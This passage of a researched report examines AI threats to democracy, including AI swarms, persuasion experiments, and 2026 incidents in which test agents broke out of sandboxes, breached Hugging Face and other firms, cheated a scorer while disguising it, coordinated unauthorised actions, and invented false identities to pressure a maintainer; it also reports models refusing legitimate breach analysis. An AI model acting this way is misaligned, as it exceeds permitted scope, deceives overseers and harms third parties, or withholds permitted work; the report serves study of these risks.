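| AI swarms fake a consensus | No | Yes | Platforms fail to detect or discourage them |
| Citizens lose their leverage | No | No | Governments listen mainly because they need people's work |

### Persuasion and independent judgement

A democracy needs voters who can form and revise their own views, even if they are not well informed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI assistants' flattery of individual users becomes a public problem only if three conditions hold: the assistants replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement, long-term memory and personalisation are widespread, and companies gain more from keeping users than from correcting them.

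Under those conditions, they argue, people's beliefs would harden, and reliance on a few similarly trained models would leave the public with fewer ways to describe its problems. These effects can occur together. Two neighbours might grow more certain of opposite opinions about immigration while both use the terms their assistants supplied. A newspaper that misleads its readers can be answered publicly by a rival, but no rival hears a private conversation with an assistant.

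Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that people overstated the danger of online "filter bubbles", which is a reason for some caution about AI. They also accept that political separation online is modest compared with that in face-to-face social networks. They think AI differs because it can respond to one person's particular doubts. It could use the same ability to reduce polarisation, for instance by putting an opponent's argument in terms the user respects. Whether AI increases or reduces polarisation depends a good deal on what companies choose to build.

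This route is possible even if the assistant has no hidden goal and the company only wants satisfied customers. But the self-directed persuasion that Bengio described to AFP requires a misaligned AI, and in his causal account he tries to explain how one might arise.

### Power in a few hands

A few people could use AI to concentrate power only if it obeyed them. Bengio described this danger in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, writing that a few people controlling superhuman AI would "accrue a level of power never before seen in human history", a passage the Journal of Democracy used to promote the essay. His claim assumes that AI becomes far more capable than people, that a few individuals control the best systems, and that the usual checks cannot restrain those individuals.

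Democracy Digest's *How democracy can defend humanity against AI's catastrophic outcomes* reproduces Bengio's account of how governments could increase their control by watching people through cameras, monitoring online discussion, and using AI in policing and weapons. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to do such work, and some of those people leak documents or refuse orders, which an obedient AI would not do.

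In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, an essay for the Digitalist Papers, Bengio (2025) covers the same three dangers he later described to RAI and the Security Council. Two of them are chaos caused by weak actors and concentration of power among strong ones. Restricting access to powerful AI reduces the first danger by keeping the technology away from terrorists, but worsens the second by leaving it with the few who already have it. Bengio proposes managing AI as a global public good, which would require the strong actors to share control.

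Power can also become concentrated in a few countries. According to BetaKit, Bengio told a Montreal conference that Canadian companies would very likely lose out if the United States and China had the most powerful AI and Canada did not. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a political form of dependence on AI developers. Developers write a document, often called a constitution, that determines which requests a model refuses and how it handles sensitive subjects. A government that buys the model also adopts those choices, although its voters had no say in them. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith and the model works exactly as its developer intended.

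Models that anyone can download and adapt are a partial solution, because a country could run one itself or share one with its neighbours. But it would still need chips from a concentrated supply chain, and someone would have to decide whose values the model should follow.

Besides concentrated power, Danielle Allen and Glen Weyl see a danger that democracies will lose control over key functions of the state. This could happen without a dictator if governments could no longer run their own services. The Journal of Democracy's *Safeguarding Democracy for the AI Era* summarises their essay alongside Bengio's.

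### Swarms and false consensus

An AI swarm is a group of AI agents that coordinate, for example by posing as separate people online. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious swarm as one whose agents have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's responses in real time. The agents also work with little human oversight and can operate across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same text on a schedule, which helped platforms catch them.

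A swarm would influence people mainly by making a view look widely shared. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to accept it, which is reasonable when those others made up their minds separately. Suppose a woman reads twenty comments about a plan to close her local hospital, and fifteen come from one swarm. She thinks she has seen twenty opinions, but she has seen at most six, because the swarm counts as one. A crowd's average guess can beat an expert's only when people's errors are independent, so a swarm damages public judgement even when some of its posts are true.

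Schroeder and colleagues describe other uses for swarms. A swarm could harass a journalist or a politician with abuse that looks spontaneous, until the target leaves public life. It could fill websites that few humans visit with propaganda, so that future AI models are trained on it and repeat it. Exposure might not hurt the operator, because once people know that many accounts are fake, they may start to dismiss real citizens as bots.

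This route requires a malicious operator but not a misaligned AI, because the swarm follows its operator's instructions. Bengio's point about cooperating agents suggests how a swarm might arise without a malicious operator. Schroeder and colleagues also allow for a case in between, in which a person starts a swarm, but its loosely governed agents abandon the constraints people built into them and act in ways that person didn't choose.

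They call these harms "conditional claims" that depend on platforms rewarding engagement more than authenticity. Platforms lose money if disgusted users leave, so they have some reason to act against swarms, though they may do only enough to keep people scrolling. Users may also move to smaller communities or rely more on news organisations they can hold to account.

### When governments no longer need people

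In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which people would lose collective influence as AI took over their roles in the economy, culture and government. This could happen without any AI rebelling. Each replacement could look sensible to the employer or ministry that makes it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues apply the idea to democratic accountability. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, labour, military service and legitimacy, and make concessions to secure them. Political scientists have found that states that get most of their income from oil or other natural resources tend to be less accountable, and income from automated production might have a similar effect. In the past, people who lost influence in one area could often use another, as when workers went on strike against politicians who ignored them. AI could weaken people's economic, ideological,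 military and political leverage at the same time. Much of this could begin long before machines can do every job.

The comparison with oil is suggestive, but the outcome is not inevitable, since Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. Most pensioners don't work or serve in the army, and governments still court them because they vote. But their votes count because officials, judges and soldiers respect the result. These people can refuse an unlawful order, so the argument is most worrying if AI replaces officials, judges and soldiers too.

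### Harm from AI that works as intended

Several of the dangers in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* come from the volume of material that agents can produce. Public offices have always relied on the effort of writing a complaint or filing an appeal to limit how many they receive. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and staff in places such as Maricopa County had to leave election work to look for documents. Agents can produce unlimited numbers of such requests at almost no cost. Each request may be honest and lawful, and an agency may be legally required to process it.

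Agencies can use AI to sort the submissions they receive, but then the sorting system determines which ones officials read. They can also charge fees or require more complicated forms, which would reduce the volume but also keep out poorer citizens. A similar imbalance affects public debate, since producing a plausible claim now takes much less effort than checking one.

Agents can also make decisions harder to challenge. A court can question an official under oath about why she refused a benefit, but if an AI refused it, the court cannot be sure that the AI's stated reasons produced the decision, and the company may treat the details as a trade secret. A caseworker handles hundreds of cases, while one AI system can process millions, too many for people to review individually. Better methods of reading a model's reasoning would help courts check its stated reasons, but there would still be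 too few judges to review every decision. Making each AI better behaved is at most a partial remedy for these harms.

### Does reward leave a lasting goal?

Bengio infers what an agent will later pursue from what its training rewards, and critics can reasonably question that inference. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. The reward had selected a behaviour that worked in training, which is a weaker effect than giving the agent a lasting goal.

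In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the step more directly. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training and gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs. One copy read invented documents saying that the grader (whatever scores the model's work) preferred one style of code, while another authority, such as the user, preferred a different style. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then measured how far each copy's code matched the grader's supposed preference.

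The models sided with the grader more often later in training, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed it to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. This supports Bengio's view that reinforcement learning can make a system chase reward at the expense of what people want. But Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another objective.

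The effect may also depend on how a company trains its models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. This was one person's project during a training course, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning does not always produce the effect. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve behaviour as well as worsen it. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved one open model's behaviour quite broadly, though the results were much weaker on others.

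Researchers have no settled theory of which goals training produces. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that future systems, trained like today's, could learn goals that persist outside training and pursue them by seeking power. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* treats the question as open and lists several competing possibilities, including the goals developers write down and distorted versions of them. Researchers have worked for a decade on reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) still finds no theory of when and why it happens, and borrows ideas from criminology to build one. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), discussion of how such traits spread during training relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

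A writer in the LessWrong discussion *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* thinks that o3 would probably not seize control of its own reward mechanism if it could, and that its drive to solve the task appears only in certain kinds of coding work. But the writer also thinks that if the trend continued, reinforcement learning would become unsafe for much the same reasons.

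A narrow tendency could be enough to endanger democracy, as with the benefits agent that reassures its minister whenever an audit is due. The objection is considerably stronger against the prediction that agents will pursue political influence over many years, because that requires a goal that persists from one task to the next.

### Will institutions adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people should think of AI as they do electricity or the internet. They expect abilities developed in the laboratory to change society only after organisations adopt them and rearrange their work, which can take decades. During that time, people would keep control over AI and learn from its failures. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, democracies have longer to respond than Bengio fears and should focus on becoming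 more resilient.

Printing and broadcasting each changed how political power worked, and societies adapted with new laws and professional habits. Some adaptation to AI is already possible. During the pandemic, Taiwan's government answered online hoaxes with accurate and funny posts within minutes, under the slogan "humour over rumour". Agencies can replace open comment boxes with systems in which residents vote on short statements, or consult randomly selected citizens, whom a swarm would struggle to impersonate. Both methods still require a reliable way to check that a participant is a real person.

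Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that AI may increase the volume and speed of public input faster than institutions can adjust. The danger is greatest where AI weakens the ability an institution needs in order to adjust. For example, a parliament that depends on agents for its information would have to notice that the information was poor before it could fix the problem. AI differs from electricity in this respect, because agents can summarise the evidence that a parliament uses to decide whether to regulate them.

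Institutions may also adapt in ways that make them less democratic. An agency flooded with comments, for example, might cope by listening only to organisations that pay for priority access and ignoring everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparison is a good reason to doubt a sudden collapse, but it gives less reason to expect that everyone will keep an equal voice.

### Are human rulers the nearer danger?

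Politicians have motives to mislead voters with or without AI. Schroeder and colleagues write that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, and may refuse to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. Cheaper surveillance also helps existing governments suppress dissent. For the next election, the candidates are probably a more immediate concern than any goals their AI systems might have. Bengio expressed a largely similar view to RAI.

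This objection does not refute the warning about agents. A ruler who replaces officials with AI removes people who might have resisted him, but he also becomes dependent on systems that may not do what he intends, with fewer people left to tell him if they fail. The objection is stronger as a guide to priorities. A law limiting how governments use AI surveillance would help whether or not agents ever develop goals, but a test for hidden goals would not stop a president from giving an obedient agent a harmful order.

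### What argument alone cannot establish

None of these arguments gives a probability. Carlsmith's case for existential risk has six premises, and the conclusion needs all of them. If someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all six are true is about 26 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it is under 5 per cent. Mild disagreement about each premise can therefore produce estimates that differ more than fivefold, and the reasoning provides no way to determine which is more accurate. The arguments about harm to democracy have fewer premises, but people have just as little basis for assigning probabilities to them.

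Bengio's case for taking even small probabilities seriously depends on how large the damage could be, which is also unknown for democracy. Schroeder and colleagues' argument is consistent with a swarm changing two hundred votes or two million, and Bengio's is consistent with an agent misleading one minister for a week or a cabinet for years. To find out which outcomes are more likely, researchers have to examine what agents have done and measure how far they can change people's minds.

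## Incidents in which AI agents acted against instructions

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had broken into real computer systems or targeted real people during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the agents to attack a target, usually a machine set up for the exercise, but the agents went beyond it. Most of the cases were break-ins, but in the British case an agent also invented false identities and used them to pressure a person. This is the closest documented link between an agent acting on its own and the manipulation Bengio described to AFP.

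### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of its production infrastructure. The company had detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and told law enforcement, but it did not yet know which model powered the agents. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

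The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online.

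At OpenAI's request, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the research organisation Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 26 August 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the shared message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the test's automatic scorer to check their method, so they put most of their effort into making the cheating look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check their method, so the attack did not raise their scores.

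Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists what the agents reached, including five customer datasets that appeared related to the test, internal credentials, a database and some of the company's code repositories. OpenAI says they also ran code on dozens of servers. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets the public uses. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had run destructive cloud commands only as simulations. The known damage was therefore mostly stolen data and credentials, plus the work of rebuilding systems.

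The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had also missed signs before the attack. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

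The agents also put pressure on each other. Some acted as recruiters, urging agents whose budgets were nearly exhausted to run experiments that would help the group, at the risk of failing their own tasks. OpenAI published the reasoning of one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". At the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board quickly joined in, although Wijk and colleagues found that they recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical. Some agents refused. When one agent proposed a polite email asking a dataset's owner for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into giving access or information. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated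 to deceive humans". The breach is good evidence that agents can persuade each other to take unauthorised actions, but it provides little evidence of how they would act towards people.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It blamed several patterns in the agents' behaviour, including cheating for reward, persistence at impossible tasks and a readiness to adopt one another's goals. It had also run the test without the protections it gives its public products. OpenAI reported that, in a later evaluation, adding the standard ChatGPT set-up could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. The agreed scope of METR and Redwood's investigation did not include the effectiveness of safeguards.

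### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. In a fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. In each case the model was playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which it must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

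Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company and stopped when it identified the company as real. By the time of the July report, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

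Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because in their written reasoning the models mostly treated the targets as simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly. It found no sign that they had pursued a goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

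Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. A Meta spokesperson promised a full account and told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like those in cases other companies had reported. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

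These disclosures are less independent of each other than they look. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who follows such cases on his blog, the testing company Irregular ran the Google test and was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The way Irregular sets up its tests may therefore explain several of the incidents. The Hugging Face breach and the British case arose in other ways.

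### False identities in the British test

AISI tests advanced models to find dangers before the public encounters them. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. They traced it to a hacking challenge that AISI had run 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

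The most serious actions came from one Mythos 5 agent that tried to put malicious code into an open-source software project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files to persuade them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code. AISI said it had never before seen an agent aim social engineering at real people.

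The attempts failed. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that several attempts came close to succeeding and that their failure depended on people being alert.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception emerged as a by-product of trying to finish the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible without going out of bounds, which may have pushed agents toward extreme methods. But agents behaved the same way in other runs, where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI had also made the behaviour easier by allowing internet access, switching off the developers' filters against misuse and giving no instruction to avoid social engineering. Anthropic's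 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) highlights the first two conditions. AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and described the evidence as mixed.

In the AISI case, a single agent tried using invented identities on one maintainer, though no one had suggested it. A malicious AI swarm would use them in much the same way, on a far larger scale.

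AISI had set the goal of solving the challenge, so the case still falls short of the self-directed persuasion in Bengio's warning. But if a local authority gave an agent an innocent goal, such as getting a road scheme approved by spring, the agent could invent residents who supported the scheme.

The failure is also weak evidence about how persuasive agents are. Maintainers of open-source software expect bad code and can read a proposed change line by line before accepting it, but a voter who hears the same claim about immigration from ten fake neighbours has no comparable way to check it.

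### Could agents enter any company?

The agents broke into some companies, including a technically expert firm with AI-based monitoring, but this is well short of being able to break into any company. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets and is known to have broken into one. Anthropic said in its July report that its models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so their victims were probably easier to break into than most. Breaking into the weakest of thousands of companies is much easier than breaking into a particular one.

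The Hugging Face incident best supports Bengio's warning, because the agents picked the company for the information it might hold. They were running code on its servers a day after finding working login details for the platform. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded failed, but an agent can fail thousands of times and still succeed if it tries quickly and nobody stops it. These agents also had large computing budgets and reduced safeguards. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

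Safeguards can also hinder defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, the models refused much of the work, apparently because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

### The banking example

There is less evidence for Bengio's other example, a banking shutdown. OpenAI and Anthropic did not name a bank among the victims, though both left some victims anonymous. The closest any agent in their accounts came to the financial system was when Mythos 5 tried to make a small payment for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and to find cryptocurrency, but both attempts failed, and it found a free email provider instead.

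On 4 July, the agents accidentally shut down an internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages by overloading it. Agents active inside a bank might cause an outage in the same way, without any plan to attack the financial system. But banks keep backup systems, and stopping payments would take much more than getting into one office computer. A collapse that wiped out savings would require far greater damage, such as corrupted account records that the bank could not restore.

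A US senator and a journalist have raised the possibility of an attack on finance. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about the Meta incident, warning that without federal standards for testing, a future model could compromise "critical infrastructure, financial systems, or sensitive data". The journalist, Forlini, named a bank or a hospital as a more serious possible target. Financial regulators would be better placed to judge the risk, since they can examine a bank's defences and see reports of failed attacks. For now, the banking example is a reasonable extrapolation from attacks on technology companies.

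### How often, and toward what end

AISI's report shows that an agent can deceive a real person without being told to. It is much harder to determine how often agents do such things, because the rate depends heavily on the test. AISI's count was 10 runs out of 122, or about one in 12. In July Anthropic found six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and it later discovered that this search had missed a case. Neither figure predicts how an agent will behave in everyday tasks such as booking a holiday.

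AISI's figures vary widely by model. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Re-enactments allow a fairer comparison because researchers can put different models in the same situation. In Anthropic's replica of a capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30 per cent of the time. However, they did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better if the target were a real company.

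The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The published cases are therefore unlikely to be one-off events, but we can't calculate how often such incidents happen without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI saw no clear sign of it outside testing. Both judgements are plausible, though people are less likely to notice misbehaviour when nobody is reviewing an agent's work.

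None of the investigations found that the agents had a political aim. The closest they came to adopting a new goal was on OpenAI's message board, where some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access, information and credentials for the group. This fits Bengio's account of instrumental goals, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

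In a *New York Times* article republished by The Star as *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Nate Soares, who runs a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, says the agents had shown a willingness to "grab useful resources". In his worst-case scenarios, those resources include people who trust an agent and could help it escape. The AISI case partly supports this, because the agent needed a maintainer's approval and tried to get it by deceit. But the agent kept this up for a few days, for a single exercise, and no incident report describes the lasting aim that a bid for political influence would require.

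### Publicity or evidence

Some critics find the coverage of these incidents sensational, or suspect the companies of using them as marketing. The *New York Times* article says that many people had long dismissed talk of AI killing everyone as hysteria or "calculated hype", and it describes the recent hacks as relatively harmless. The suspicion of marketing is understandable, because a company that admits its model got past another firm's security is also advertising how capable the model is.

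Bengio answers that independent experts have validated the behaviour, and his post of 11 September cites METR's report alongside OpenAI's. He is right on the basic facts. Hugging Face discovered and announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI can't have staged the announcement. AISI, a government body that sells no models, disclosed failings in its own monitoring. GitHub, the website that hosted the open-source project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, which would be an expensive step to take just for attention.

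The three outside investigators were unpaid and spent six days at OpenAI, but they worked under limits. OpenAI defined the period they studied, agreed the list of questions with them and could redact non-public information from their report. The investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack. They had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their work strongly confirms that the agents cooperated and cheated, but details of the agents' motives are less certain.

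The charge of sensationalism is more persuasive about the word "rogue", which suggests an AI that has turned against its makers, because these agents were mostly trying to pass a test. But some early reporting was too generous to the agents. In July Forlini wrote that OpenAI's models might not have considered their behavior cheating. A month later, the published transcripts showed agents discussing how to hide it from the scorer.

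## Experiments on whether AI can change political minds

Tens of thousands of people have discussed politics with a chatbot in experiments on how persuasive AI is. A single conversation typically moved opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and AI was more persuasive than human experts in persuasion. But most of the change faded within months, and when a chatbot argued covertly for eight weeks, its users' opinions hardly moved.

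### How a persuasion experiment works

A persuasion effect is the average difference in opinion or behaviour between people exposed to a message and a comparison group. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for free bus travel. They ask 2,000 people to rate their support from 0 to 100, then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The first group talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for free buses, while the comparison group talks with a chatbot about cooking. Afterwards everyone rates free buses again. If average support is now 58 in the first group and 51 in the comparison group, the persuasion effect is 7 points.

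People who choose to argue with a chatbot about buses probably differ from people who don't. Random assignment spreads such differences fairly evenly between large groups. The comparison group accounts for anything else that might change people's answers, such as news of a fare rise or answering the same question twice. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and shows whether the chatbot won over opponents or only encouraged supporters. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later, since a person who agrees at the end of a chat may later return to their old opinion.

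A 7-point effect is an average. It could mean that everyone became slightly more supportive of free buses, or that one person in ten moved by 70 points, and neither is the same as 7 per cent of people changing sides.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied why some chatbots persuade better than others. They recruited 76,977 UK adults, who each talked with one of 19 language models (the systems that run chatbots) about issues from a list of 707. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven, or about nine minutes.

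The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of these conversations remained.

A model's size mattered less than how its developers had trained it. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

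Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked one to send. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. A campaign with a modest budget could presumably do the same, as could a company that didn't intend to build a political persuader but kept selecting the replies that got customers to agree.

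The researchers estimated that an AI combining the best model, instructions and training could shift people's political views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start.

### Voters and candidates

Changing someone's choice of president is a harder test of AI persuasion than changing their opinion on transport funding, which many people hold only loosely and may give up easily. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle's commentary in *Science*, puts the number of participants at over 5,800, plus 500 in a further experiment on a ballot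 measure. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

In the United States, talking for about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The Spokesman-Review describes one such conversation, in which the chatbot mentioned consumer privacy legislation Harris had supported in California and a $1.6 million fine against the Trump Organization for tax fraud. The Trump supporter replied that Harris was "starting to look really trustworthy".

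The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where about one voter in ten said the conversation had led them to support the chatbot's candidate when they hadn't before, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Americans had probably already heard so much about Trump and Harris that a chatbot could add little. Argyle notes that effects on views of candidates were smaller and less consistent than effects on views of issues. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary on media researcher Fabio Giglietto's website.

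These shifts are larger than those researchers usually find for television advertisements, which have very little effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. But in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements in two experiments with 10,417 people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reported that seven newer models outperformed such advertisements on two issues. The models may have improved, though the choice of issue and advertisement also affects the result.

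### Champions and canvassers

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, in which AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. However, most of the humans were not experts, and the models were older.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, collecting 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal, then exchanged text messages about it with a human or an AI without being told which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

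The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000 and the debaters chose the issues. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
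| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then made about 50 per cent more factual claims, but they improved by one point, which could easily have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with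 a human.

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and message length. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Under the limits, it did only as well as the coached debaters. This suggests that the AI had won by supplying more material, and that it might lose much of its advantage in speech, such as on the telephone, because it can't talk five times as fast as a person and still make sense.

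### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, the same researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They tested their AI against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

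Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI can also have sizeable effects on political behaviour, such as signing petitions. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that got people to act, and conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act. Experiments on opinions are therefore an uncertain guide to turnout, protest or votes.

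### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies after a gap of five to ten months. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

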